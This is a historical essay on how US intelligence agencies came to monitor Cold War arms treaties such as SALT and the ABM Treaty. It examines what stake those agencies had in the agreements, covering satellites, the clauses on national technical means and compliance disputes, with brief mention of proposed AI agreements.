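# Giving security agencies a stake in verification and cooperative threat reduction

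## What it means to give an agency a stake in an agreement

An arms control agreement is a commitment between states to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons. The organizations that know most about those weapons are usually the intelligence agencies, military commands and weapons laboratories that a state built to watch, threaten or arm against the other side. An agreement can work against their interests. During the Cold War, the study of Soviet forces was one of the largest items in the American intelligence budget, perhaps the largest, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2010). A treaty that made those forces smaller and more predictable would seem to put that money at risk. Yet some of these organizations became necessary to the agreements. American intelligence agencies monitored the treaties from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union,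 and after 1991 Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give intelligence agencies a similar role in agreements on AI.

An agency has a stake in an agreement if it gets a benefit from the agreement that it would lose if the agreement ended. Money it would have received anyway does not count. In 1985 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) traced most of the difficulties of checking arms treaties to the fact that the two superpowers were negotiating limits while working hard to keep their threats against each other credible. An agency that serves both purposes may help an agreement or get in its way, and which it does may depend partly on its stake.

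### The terms, applied to one missile limit

Suppose two rivals, North and South, agree that each may keep 100 long-range missiles in underground silos, with no more than three warheads on each missile. South's intelligence agency photographs North from space and counts the silos. This is monitoring, which means collecting and analyzing information about what another party is doing. Verification is the judgment, based on monitoring and other evidence, of whether that party is keeping the agreement. If the photographs show a 101st silo, an analyst can measure it, but somebody else has to decide whether it breaks the agreement and whether it is worth raising with North.

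The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) treats this final evaluation as essentially political, because treaty language can be unclear and the evidence almost always leaves some doubt. Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014) also distinguishes gathering information from judging compliance, but then uses "monitoring" and "verification" interchangeably, as many people in the field do. American procedure separates the two, with the Secretary of State signing the verification assessment that goes to the Senate with a treaty and the intelligence agencies writing their own monitoring assessment (*The Foreign Service Journal*, 2009).

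South's satellites are part of its national technical means (NTM), the satellites, sensors and signals collection that a state itself operates to monitor a treaty without entering the other party's territory. NTM are much better at counting silos than warheads. In *Strategic Arms Limitation and Intelligence*, a 1971 address, CIA head Richard Helms said that the United States could count silos, launch pads and aircraft, but that nobody had found a way to tell from 100 miles up how many warheads a missile carried. Mobile missiles fell in between. The CIA expected to notice a forbidden mobile program, but perhaps only after a year.

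On-site inspection, meaning monitoring by foreign or international personnel inside the inspected state, can close the gap. South's inspectors choose one of North's missiles and count what it carries. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for New START* (2010) made this argument for New START, the US-Russian treaty signed that year. Inspection also bears directly on stakes because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, a state runs its satellites with or without a treaty, but its inspectors are allowed in only under one.

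Cooperative threat reduction (CTR) goes beyond monitoring, in that one state pays to secure, dismantle or redirect another's weapons, materials and expertise. Say North starts with 150 missiles and cannot afford to scrap the extra 50. South pays to cut them up, guard the material from their warheads, and move some of the designers into civilian work, which is known as redirection. CTR programs began with the Nunn-Lugar amendment of November 1991, which authorized $400 million from the US defense budget as the Soviet Union fell apart, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012).

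### Five kinds of stake

The most familiar benefit to an agency is a funded mission. In 1988 the US Senate was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Senate's intelligence committee devoted 48 of the 206 meetings and hearings it recorded over two years to the treaty. Through its review of whether the intelligence agencies could monitor the treaty, the committee got the administration to commit to funding more intelligence collection (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate*, 1989).

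The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had options ready in May 1988. Its director preferred one that would add coverage of treaty sites "without penalizing coverage of current intelligence requirements" (National Reconnaissance Office, *NRO START/INF Collection Initiatives*, 1988). Twelve days later, President Reagan endorsed a multiyear program and asked that after 1989 its cost come on top of the 2 percent real growth already planned for national security spending (Reagan Library, 1988). It is debatable how much of this was a stake in the strict sense, because Reagan also said the country had to keep pace with other nations' technology with or without future agreements. The agencies might therefore have kept the new satellites even if the treaties had collapsed.

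An agreement can also protect the agency's own equipment. In the 1972 SALT agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means (NTM), as The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes. That promise is valuable to an organization whose most important equipment orbits over a hostile country. Agency property also figures in the usual American explanation of why the negotiators never defined NTM. According to that explanation, reported in SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, the Soviet Union would not recognize US intelligence activities based in third countries as legitimate, and the United States would not accept a definition that didn't.

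Access to information is a separate benefit, because it depends on the other side's cooperation and no budget can buy it. In *New START Treaty*, a floor speech she gave as chair of the intelligence committee, Senator Dianne Feinstein (2010) said the treaty would provide 18 inspections a year, regular data on Russian forces and an identifying code for every missile and heavy bomber. American inspectors had not visited a Russian base under the previous treaty since it expired a year earlier. Feinstein cited a press report that the agencies were telling Congress they would have to point more satellites at Russia without the treaty, leaving fewer to support troops in Iraq and Afghanistan.

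A stake can also mean a say in the terms. An agency that must later answer for monitoring a limit has a strong claim to be heard on whether the limit makes sense. Richard Helms expected the president to hold the CIA responsible, so he wanted precise clauses that his people could check. CIA officers ended up helping to write definitions of weapons, although Helms insisted that the agency was neither for nor against a treaty. This influence can serve the agency as well as the agreement. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* quotes an analysis that saw a potential conflict of interest, because the intelligence agencies build and operate the collection systems and also assess verification. They may be tempted to promote provisions that make collection easier whether or not arms control needs them.

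Paid employment gives a stake mostly to people outside the paying state's government. A weapons designer whose salary has stopped may accept a grant for civilian research and would lose it if the program closed. The State Department funded such grants, partly through an international science center in Moscow, so that scientists would not sell their knowledge to other countries or to terrorists.

### An agency's position with and without an agreement

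Invented numbers can illustrate what happens to South's agency. With no agreement, it employs 1,000 people to study North's missiles. It can see 100 silos, but each missile might carry one to ten warheads. Under the agreement, North declares three warheads per missile and inspectors check a sample. South's legislature feels safer, so it cuts 300 forecasting posts and adds 200 for monitoring. Then the 101st hole appears, a dispute begins, and the legislature pays for 150 more people to investigate.

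| | No agreement | Agreement, no dispute | Agreement, open dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | 1,000 | 900 | 1,050 |
| Estimate of North's warheads | 100 to 1,000 | About 300 | About 300, plus any in a hidden silo |
| On-site inspections | None | Yes | Yes |
| Interference with satellites | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A director who cares only about headcount prefers no agreement to a quiet one, while a director who wants to know how many warheads North has prefers either kind of agreement to none. So whether an agreement benefits the agency on balance depends on what its leaders value and on how deeply the agency is cut. The cuts may be small. SIPRI quotes Harold Brown, a US defense secretary of the SALT years, as saying that tracking Soviet strategic forces was the highest intelligence priority with or without SALT.

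The best-known real answer to the question came from James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, who said of New START that "from an intelligence perspective only" the United States was better off with it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates his answer to November 16, 2010. Clapper served the administration that had negotiated the treaty, so his view calls for some caution. But he did stand to gain access, and the year without inspections had shown the effect of not having it.

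### Why suspicion can pay as well as compliance

The right-hand column of the table is awkward because the agency is largest when the agreement survives but people doubt that North is keeping it. An undisputed agreement still needs monitoring, but a dispute increases that need and makes the agency's opinion count for more.

Analysts have some of this work to do whether or not the other side complies. A declassified paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office describes a "SALT Warning function" that covers threats arising under full compliance, such as the unexpected effects of technology the agreement permits. It also covers threats from partial noncompliance, including interference with NTM.

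Estimates of another country's weapons carry wide margins of error, and someone has to choose between a cautious reading and a hopeful one. SIPRI argues that institutional interest will affect that choice even among honest people. Few outsiders can correct them, because the evidence is secret and, as SIPRI notes in the same study, most people could not assess the monitoring technology even if they had the full details.

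The American nuclear weapons laboratories clearly had an interest in doubts about verification, because a ban on underground tests would have ended work they wanted to continue. In the 1950s and 1960s, influential scientists and administrators encouraged the laboratories to devise ways a country might cheat without being detected. One idea, first proposed in 1959–60, was "decoupling", which meant setting off the bomb in a large cavity to conceal the explosion. This was a serious technical argument, but it also suited the people making it. The laboratories had no stake in a test ban, so nothing held them back from arguing that a ban was unverifiable. A monitoring agency, by contrast, loses its inspections and the protection of its satellites if it raises so many alarms that the treaty dies. If it has any interest in doubt, it is in doubts large enough to justify more collection but too small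 to end the agreement.

An incentive does not prove that anyone acted on it. In early 1988 American agencies disagreed about the number of Soviet SS-20s, mobile missiles that the INF Treaty banned. Moscow declared 650. The CIA estimated about 700 and the Defense Intelligence Agency 1,000 to 1,200, according to a newspaper report filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading critic, used the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimates to accuse Moscow of hiding missiles. The uncertainty thus gave the people who made the estimates considerable influence in the ratification debate. But the same newspaper, relying on unnamed sources, reported that officials who wanted the treaty ratified had pushed the Defense Intelligence Agency's director to lower his number, and that he had refused.

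### Two arrangements and three tests

Giving one's own agency a role is quite different from paying a rival's specialists. South's government can order its intelligence agency to count silos and can replace a director who refuses. It has to worry about whether the agency does the job fairly and what the agency tells the legislature. South has no such authority over North's missile designers. It can offer them money, but North's government still controls their institutes and may want them to go on designing missiles. The money may also free North's own funds for new weapons, even if the scientists carry out every funded project honestly. Opponents raised this objection about Soviet funds when Congress debated the Nunn-Lugar program, and the Congressional Research Service says members raised it repeatedly in later years.

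Evaluating either arrangement means finding out whether the organization did the new work, whether it came to support the agreement, and whether its old threatening activity shrank. Evidence of the new work is the easiest to get, because inspections and completed research projects leave records. Support is harder to assess, because an intelligence agency may avoid taking sides under its professional rules, and a scientist on a grant has an obvious reason to praise the grant.

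The last question is the hardest, because the activity is secret and may shrink for unrelated reasons, such as a collapsing economy. It may even grow, since, as SIPRI notes, the data that one office uses to confirm compliance can help another aim missiles. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the two superpowers open their skies to each other's reconnaissance aircraft, poor targeting information was the main weakness in American plans for a nuclear attack on Soviet forces, and the flights would have helped fix it. The same problem would arise under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for unilateral AI dominance, if the agencies preparing the sabotage also did the monitoring.

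Passing one test does not mean passing the others. South's agency might count North's silos accurately every month while its director tells the legislature that nobody can verify the treaty. The agency might also support the treaty because inspections improve its target lists. A missile designer in North might finish a civilian project on time and sincerely hope the program continues, while spending half the week on a new warhead.

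## 1958–1972: Intelligence agencies become the monitors of arms treaties

The American Vela satellites were, in effect, the first used for treaty verification, according to The Space Review. In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect a secret nuclear explosion. The following spring, two American panels, one on high-altitude tests and one on seismic signals, recommended a research program. The Defense Department agreed to run it, and it became Project Vela. Its satellites could detect the flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere or in space, and the United States used them to monitor the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which it signed with the Soviet Union and Britain in August 1963.

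Satellites can detect a nuclear explosion by its light and radiation, but a missile in its silo gives off no such signal, so an agency that wants to count missiles has to find and photograph each one. By 1963 the United States had satellites, built for espionage, that could begin to do this.

### Satellites in place of inspectors

CORONA, a satellite program that the CIA ran with the Air Force, had its first success in August 1960, a few months after the last U-2 spy plane flew over Soviet territory. Each satellite dropped its film to Earth in a capsule, and interpreters in Washington searched the pictures for airfields, submarines and missile bases. From 1963 another satellite, GAMBIT, photographed a small number of the targets CORONA had located, in enough detail for analysts to estimate things like a missile's range.

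The designers of the first CORONA camera aimed to distinguish objects 20 to 25 feet across, according to Clarence Smith in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, a chapter of a CIA history. The last version could pick out objects of five to seven feet. By September 1964 CORONA had photographed all 25 intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) complexes that the Soviet Union then had, and in 1968 American analysts were confident enough to write that no new ones had appeared in the past year. Checking an arms control limit requires negative statements like this one, as well as the ordinary intelligence work of finding missile bases.

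In October 1971, Helms told the National War College that American governments had insisted on being able to check any agreement, while Soviet governments had refused the kind of on-site inspection Washington would find useful. A broad agreement therefore had to wait until the United States could monitor one from outside the Soviet Union. He said the agencies had developed their tools to fill gaps in intelligence, but the tools turned out to be very useful for verification too.

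Helms sounds more guarded in *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. At the June 1969 meeting, President Nixon called verification capability the major new factor, but complained that the intelligence agencies had been 50 percent too low between 1965 and 1968. When an official asked whether the capability could be neutralized, Helms replied, "Sure, very easily." He said that clouds continuously covered more than half of the areas his people had to search. He said only that the agencies could probably give timely warning of cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance. By that standard, a treaty could be verifiable even if small violations went undetected.

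The claim that satellites made SALT possible comes largely from people who ran the satellites or wrote their official history. Helms made it at a 1972 ceremony for CORONA, and Smith repeats it. But Nixon's 1969 remark also supports it, and he was not flattering the agencies that day.

### The Verification Panel

In the summer of 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would hold talks. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia ended that plan for the Johnson administration, and Nixon then delayed the talks further because he thought the government had not prepared enough. In March 1969 the White House's *National Security Study Memorandum 28* (1969) ordered officials to prepare an American position, and its addressees included the director of central intelligence, Richard Helms. Some of Helms's staff disliked the delay, but after seeing the problems that came up in the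 talks, they admitted that the earlier preparation had been inadequate.

In July 1969 the White House created the Verification Panel to evaluate whether the United States could monitor Soviet military activity under an agreement. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, chaired it. Helms sat on it for the CIA, with senior officials from the State Department, the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In *First Meeting of Verification Committee*, Lynn (1969) suggested that Kissinger ask the group, among other questions, exactly what American intelligence could monitor then and in the future. Over time the panel became the main forum for every technical aspect of SALT, and it had met nearly fifty times by October 1972, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume of SALT records.

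Officials called the panel's method the "building block" approach. They took one weapon system at a time, such as ICBMs, and listed the ways a treaty might limit it. For each possible limit, they worked out whether the United States could verify it without Soviet help. Then they combined the limits into model agreements and assessed how confidently the United States could verify each agreement as a whole and how it would affect the two sides' forces. The National Security Council received a set of options, and the president chose among them. Helms thought this took far more work than writing one American position and trying to persuade Moscow to accept it, and many of the studies covered limits that no early agreement was going to include.

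The intelligence agencies had considerable power under this method. At a meeting in October 1969, Helmut Sonnenfeldt of Kissinger's staff said that a strategically acceptable option could still be unacceptable if it was sensitive to cheating, according to the White House's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1969). If other officials accepted that rule, a finding that nobody could monitor a limit came close to a veto. Helms said that the CIA reached these findings with the other departments on the panel, but that its opinion carried extra weight because monitoring was its specialty.

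The Soviet side seems to have prepared quite differently. According to *International Negotiation*, a volume printed for Senate hearings, the United States handled SALT as if it were a scientific problem, while the Soviets regarded it as a political process.

The CIA kept its SALT organization small, with only four full-time officers in October 1971. Total work since January 1969 was approaching 100 man-years, an average of about 35 people at a time, so most of the work fell to analysts who also had other jobs. The CIA also sent a three-man team to the talks in Helsinki and Vienna, where its senior expert advised the American delegation but was not a delegate. Helms said he had chosen not to build a large permanent staff because SALT would last a long time and belonged in the agency's regular work. People whose jobs exist only because of a treaty have a reason to want it to last, and Helms's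 decision meant that the CIA had hardly any people in that position.

### How monitoring shaped the limits

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (1972), or ABM Treaty, allowed each country to defend two areas against ballistic missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. The five-year Interim Agreement on strategic offensive arms (1972) froze the building of new launchers for long-range missiles. The table compares their terms with what Helms had told the War College seven months earlier.

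| Possible subject of a limit | What the CIA expected to be able to do | Result in May 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ICBM launchers | Count them | No new construction |
| Mobile ICBMs | Detect a program after perhaps a year and estimate its size roughly | No limit |
| Warheads inside a missile | Not count them | No limit |
| Bombers | Count them | No limit |
| Missile defenses using future technology, such as lasers | Make no promise until it knew what they would look like | No deployment; specific limits left for later talks |

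The freeze on ICBMs closely matched what the intelligence agencies could monitor. It contained no figure for either side's land-based launchers. The State Department (1972), in its letter sending the agreements to Nixon, gave the American total as 1,054 and estimated the Soviet total at about 1,618, including launchers under construction. The Soviet figure was an American estimate, so the intelligence agencies had in effect supplied the baseline. An analyst then needed no Soviet data to check the freeze, because a silo that appeared in one year's photographs but not the previous year's would be enough to raise the question of a violation.

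The rules on missile size followed the same logic, with less success. The United States worried that the Soviet Union would replace lighter missiles with ones like the SS-9, the largest in its arsenal. The negotiators could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", but they did agree that neither side would enlarge its silos by more than 10 to 15 percent. A silo's opening, at least, is visible from above. The American delegation then announced its own definition, based on volume, which the Soviets had not accepted.

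The CIA also worked on defining the weapons to be limited. Helms described how everyone in Washington could agree to limit strategic bombers until somebody asked whether to define them by size, weight or range. If they chose range, they also had to decide where to measure it from. Each government favored definitions that covered as much of the other's force and as little of its own as possible. For missiles, the two sides settled the range question by defining an ICBM as a land-based ballistic missile that could fly farther than the shortest distance between the two mainlands, measured from the American northeast to the Soviet northwest.

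Mobile missiles are an example of how weak monitoring can lead to a stricter proposal. If the limit were, say, 100 mobile missiles, an agency that could estimate the total only roughly might be unable to tell 100 from 130, whereas one confirmed launcher would violate a complete ban. Helms added that the Soviets had little reason to endanger the whole agreement for a handful of missiles, and that the CIA could detect cheating large enough to matter. The panel's study therefore left two choices, a ban or a ceiling with a large margin of uncertainty.

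The American negotiators asked for the ban, but the Soviets replied that neither side had such missiles and that a freeze should not cover them. On May 20, 1972, six days before the signing, the United States withdrew its proposal and stated unilaterally that it would consider deploying the missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The CIA's analysis shaped the American position without deciding the outcome.

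#### Warheads and film capsules

Warheads were even harder to monitor. By 1969 the United States was developing multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to attack several targets. Satellites could not photograph the inside of a missile's nose cone, so the practical way to limit MIRVs was to ban flight tests. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) then found a problem with its own satellites, which, like a MIRV test, released several objects in space when they dropped their film capsules. CORONA and GAMBIT carried two capsules each, and HEXAGON, the planned replacement for CORONA, would carry four.

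Elliot Richardson of the State Department was unhappy that nobody could define a ban that would stop MIRV tests but still permit the satellites to operate, and he intended to try writing one himself, according to *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969) from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO). A few days later Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reported that his people had considered weight, propulsion, atmospheric drag, and the time and place of release, but that none of these distinguished a film capsule from a warhead reliably enough for a treaty. Another NRO officer warned that if the agreement treated a change in the number of capsules as suspicious, the first HEXAGON launch would bring a Soviet challenge.

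The evidence isn't enough to conclude that the NRO blocked limits on MIRVs to protect its satellites. Such limits had plenty of other opponents. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs told Nixon in June 1969 that even a one-year halt in testing would bother him, because the military wanted the extra warheads to attack more targets. The Soviets, who thought they were behind, also refused to give up testing.

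The ability to monitor a weapon made a limit on it possible, but governments still had to want one. The Interim Agreement left out bombers, for example, even though the CIA could count them.

### The SA-5 dispute

The hardest test of the CIA's neutrality concerned the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile that the Soviet Union was deploying at nearly 100 complexes. If the SA-5 could also hit incoming warheads, or could be upgraded to do so, the Soviet Union would have the kind of nationwide missile defense that the ABM Treaty was supposed to forbid. Some American defense technologists and military officers thought this was a real danger. The CIA disagreed and said so during the treaty negotiations.

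Smith recounts that American collectors had never intercepted a signal from the SA-5's radar, so the CIA could not prove that the system was unable to stop missiles. The agency argued instead that no government would stake its survival on a defense it had never tested, and that the CIA would detect the tests. An intelligence estimate of February 1971 added that Soviet leaders were cautious about defense and would probably not see secret upgrades as a workable way to change the strategic balance.

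A critic could point out that this conclusion was convenient for anyone who wanted a treaty, since negotiators could leave the SA-5 alone if it was harmless. Helms used the case to explain that his officers should know what each answer would mean for policy and remain "steadfastly indifferent" to it. Some evidence suggests that they did. Sayre Stevens, a CIA official who had worked on Soviet defenses throughout the 1960s, later wrote that the intelligence agencies had always believed the SA-5 was for aircraft. During the Vienna talks in June 1970, a Soviet official said that converting it into a missile defense would require replacing virtually every component. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his account matched what the CIA had been telling American officials for years.

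Smith traces such disputes to rivalry between the CIA and the armed services. The CIA considered itself objective and suspected the services of ulterior motives, while the services thought its analysts were ignorant of military realities. Smith thinks neither side was entirely wrong.

The negotiators dealt with the SA-5 by banning tests that an intelligence agency might well detect, even if it never learned what the missile could do. Article VI of the ABM Treaty prohibits giving non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the capability to counter strategic missiles, and also prohibits testing them "in an ABM mode". In *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the American delegation listed events that it would count as such a test, including firing an interceptor at a target that followed the path of a strategic missile, or to an altitude where no aircraft would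 be.

In August 1972 Lew Allen, by then a major general, told the NRO's director that the American statement implied a firm obligation to provide the intelligence needed to watch for these events. He was writing about a particular satellite program, most probably the signals satellite JUMPSEAT. Before the treaty, he said, the ability to catch a hidden missile defense had not seemed urgent, because Soviet work of this kind had been fairly easy to identify. Allen was using a term of the agreement to argue that his own program had become more valuable.

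### The clauses on national technical means

Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three paragraphs on national technical means of verification (NTM). Some recent draft treaties on AI copy these paragraphs.

*Permission to monitor.* To provide assurance of compliance, each party "shall use" the national technical means (NTM) at its disposal in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law. The word "satellite" does not appear. Helms had predicted almost this wording the previous October and said that Washington and Moscow would have no misunderstanding about what it meant. The Soviets knew about American reconnaissance and had their own, but they would not openly agree to anything that looked like a violation of their territorial sovereignty. The reference to international law let both governments accept satellites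 without mentioning them, but it would not have protected a spy plane in Soviet airspace.

*Non-interference.* Each party promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification (NTM), as long as they operate in accordance with the article's first paragraph. The State Department said this would prohibit, for example, interfering with a satellite in orbit. The promise had practical value because the Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970. The ABM Treaty also assigned questions of unintended interference to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. One of the agreed statements protected equipment on the ground as well, by exempting radars used as NTM from a limit on the power of large radars, which might support a missile defense.

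*Limits on concealment.* Each party promises not to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification by national technical means (NTM). The same paragraph lets both parties keep their current practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. Soviet crews would have violated the promise if they had begun stretching nets over silo fields in 1973 to hide new construction, but not if they had kept building submarines under the same roofs as before. The American delegation was evidently uneasy about this, since it made a formal statement stressing the article's importance for the places where submarines were fitted out or berthed. According to a later NRO paper, the Soviets still loaded their missile silos at night and kept solid covers over submarine yards.

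These paragraphs protected a satellite whether analysts used its photographs to check the Interim Agreement or to choose targets. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) understood how much it gained from this. Its undated *Background Paper on Arms Control Satellites*, written some time after 1972, considered whether the United States should build a satellite solely for verification, perhaps jointly with the Soviet Union. The paper objected to the cost, about $500 million for development and about $100 million in recurring costs. It also objected on legal grounds that once one satellite was the official monitor, the Soviets might feel entitled to treat the rest as "espionage" satellites and interfere with them. The others would lose what the paper called the "NTM umbrella".

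### Secrecy against stronger protection

In May 1969, before the talks started, NASA head Thomas Paine proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite for verification, so that the secret ones could remain secret. He also pointed out that if a secret satellite found a violation, the government could use evidence from the open one to challenge it. The administration turned him down, but the historian Dwayne Day explains in The Space Review that Paine had identified a real difficulty. Members of Congress and the public would trust a treaty only if they knew the government could check it, and the intelligence agencies did not want the government to admit that the satellites existed.

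Officials called this admission the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance. In early 1971, after French press reports of interference with an American satellite, NATO allies worried that a SALT agreement might lack a specific promise of non-interference. Such a promise would protect the NRO's satellites, but the NRO worried instead about the discussion of its work in an international forum. It asked the CIA to remind State Department officials of the secrecy rules.

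The United States had planned to put an interpretive statement on the record, declaring that the NTM article would not require changes in current operating practices. The statement would have strengthened the legal position of existing satellites and of listening posts in third countries. The Soviets had agreed to stay silent about it, but in February 1972, in the final months of the negotiations, they withdrew that agreement and said they would reply that the article was adequate by itself. The Joint Chiefs still wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted at least a formal one for the record. The CIA sided with the State Department and the arms control agency, which wanted no statement. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, noted speculation that without a statement the Soviets might one day challenge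 the satellites or the listening posts.

So the CIA accepted less certain legal protection to avoid a public argument about what it was protecting. In June the State Department wrote to Nixon, in nearly the same words as the disputed sentence, that the article required no changes in current operating practices.

### What the agencies gained

Helms insisted that the CIA was neither for nor against a treaty, but he also told the War College that he would be "extremely gratified" if his agency's work allowed real limits on the arms race, especially since people often accused it of housing Cold Warriors. He could hope for such limits and still forbid his staff to argue for them. The address was secret, so he wasn't performing for the public, but he was asking government officials to support his agency, which gave him a reason to present it as useful and impartial.

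The history of the satellite budget is better evidence than what he said. In the spring of 1969 the administration canceled HEXAGON to save money. Helms objected, and Roland Inlow, a CIA official who had helped plan for SALT, quickly produced papers showing that the American proposals depended on wide-area photographs that only HEXAGON would provide. Other CIA studies found that a competing project, a crewed Air Force space station, would take blurred pictures. Nixon restored HEXAGON and canceled the space station. The Budget Bureau tried to kill HEXAGON again in November 1969, but by then the talks had begun and the intelligence agencies agreed that they needed it more than ever.

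This large benefit came from the negotiations, three years before there was any agreement to lose. In 1969 the NRO had planned four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year, and it calculated that SALT would at worst require six of each, at an additional cost of $144 million. The extra money did not arrive after the signing. The NRO launched three HEXAGONs and four GAMBITs in 1972 and only two of each by 1975, because the satellites had become so capable that fewer of them could do both jobs. Hans Mark, who directed the NRO in the late 1970s, remembered its budget as essentially flat in the first half of the decade.

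Not all NRO officers saw SALT as an opportunity. One colonel wrote in June 1972 that Congress already accepted other reasons for the satellite program, and he worried that too many outsiders were speaking for its budget. Coyle thought the agencies would keep collecting information about threats to the United States whether or not a treaty covered them. During the negotiations, the NRO repeatedly tried to dampen what one of its officers called "patent optimism" about verification. An agency determined to get a treaty would have encouraged that optimism. The NRO would have to answer for the results, and in 1971 it asked for a formal consulting role on the panel's working group so that other agencies would stop making promises on its behalf.

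The agencies' clearest stake in 1972 was therefore legal protection for their monitoring. Either government could withdraw from the agreements on six months' notice, which would end its promises not to interfere with verification or impede it by concealment. The agencies also had a say in what the United States proposed, although the Verification Panel had given them that before there was a treaty. *The CIA and Arms Control* (2020), a chapter in a history of the agency, describes monitoring and verification as another role for the intelligence machinery as arms races gave way to some arms control. That is right, but in 1972 the role was mostly an addition to work the agencies would have done anyway.

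### The Soviet services

Much less is known about the Soviet side, and most of it comes from Americans. Helms said that in 1970 the Soviet Union launched about three times as many reconnaissance satellites as the United States. When the Soviet delegation discussed verification informally late that year, the Americans understood it to want protection for Soviet satellites. The non-interference clause applied to both countries, so it also benefited the Soviet services that used the photographs. They probably needed that protection less than the American agencies did, because they could learn a good deal about American weapons from public sources and from spies in an open society.

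It is unclear whether the KGB or the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, had nearly as much influence on the terms as the CIA. Helms said that Moscow kept its delegation under tight control and that only a few of its members had access to facts about Soviet weapons that the entire American delegation knew. When the chief American negotiator described some details of Soviet ICBMs, Helms said, the Soviets raised their eyebrows and busily took notes.

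## 1972–1987: Compliance disputes test the agencies' new role

The 1972 agreements had no court and no penalties. A government that suspected cheating could complain, build more weapons or withdraw. Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that first met in Geneva in May 1973 and then at least twice a year. The two delegations, each made up of a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, met in private. The American delegation included a senior intelligence officer, who advised it on how to discuss Soviet weapons without revealing American sources.

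Most of the Commission's work was routine, such as writing procedures for scrapping old launchers. Compliance disputes were harder on the intelligence agencies, which might now find evidence that would damage an agreement protecting their own satellites. Both supporters and opponents of arms control were also waiting to use whatever the agencies reported.

### How a suspicion reached Geneva

The fullest public account of the process is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing. The committee released it six weeks after the hearing, while the Senate was considering the SALT II treaty. The witnesses were Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, who said he was speaking only for himself. Graybeal had spent 14 years at the CIA before working on arms control, returned to the agency in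 1976 and retired in January 1979. Two serving CIA officials, Raymond McCrory and Howard Stoertz, also answered questions.

By 1979, analysts were comparing all new intelligence on Soviet strategic weapons with the terms of the agreements, under a steering group that covered all the intelligence agencies. If they saw a possible problem, a working group of the National Security Council reviewed the evidence and prepared options. Difficult cases went to a committee of department and agency heads, which had replaced the Verification Panel. The president decided whether to raise the matter, and the commissioner followed his instructions in Geneva.

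The intelligence agencies therefore started the process and took part in the discussion, but they didn't make the decision. There were no written criteria for it. Buchheim thought the government should avoid complaints that would expose sources, annoy everyone over something trivial or use more intelligence resources than the subject was worth. Otherwise, he said, cases were decided ad hoc.

### The SA-5 radar

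One of the first complaints concerned the SA-5, the anti-aircraft missile that the CIA had judged harmless during the negotiations. In 1973 and 1974, American monitors watching Soviet ballistic missile tests came to believe that an SA-5 radar had tracked the missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing an air-defense radar "in an ABM mode". The Soviets might have been turning the SA-5 into a missile defense, collecting data to design a new one, or using a convenient radar to measure their own missile's performance. The last use would not have been a violation by the American definition, because the United States had announced in April 1972 that it would not object to radars used for range safety or instrumentation.

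The United States did not complain immediately. Graybeal defended the delay, saying officials had to be sure of their facts and think several moves ahead, as in chess. In early 1975 the United States asked for a special session of the Commission, where it raised compliance questions for the first time. The Soviets replied that they had not tested any air-defense radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit the use of other radars for range safety or instrumentation. Soon afterward, the Americans saw the activity stop.

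Graybeal considered this a success and cited it as proof that the Commission could settle a sensitive matter without exposing intelligence sources. He also admitted that the American exemption may have hurt the American case. Nobody established what the radar had been doing, and if the Soviets had wanted only a few sets of measurements, they might already have had them. The State Department replied to this worry in a July 1979 report printed with the hearing, saying that a real upgrade would have required extensive, visible changes to the rest of the SA-5 system. American monitors had seen none, which fits the CIA's original view that the missile was meant for use against aircraft.

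### Late dismantling and other complaints

The monitors got a clearer answer in a dispute over old missile silos. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union have more than 740 submarine missile launchers only if it scrapped an older launcher for each additional one. Procedures that the Commission wrote in 1974 gave the Soviets four months from the day a new submarine left for sea trials to finish scrapping the old launchers. In 1975 the American agencies predicted that the Soviets would report six launchers above 740, but they reported 23. McCrory said the agencies then checked and found that the Soviet figure was right. The excess was not a violation, because the Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers.

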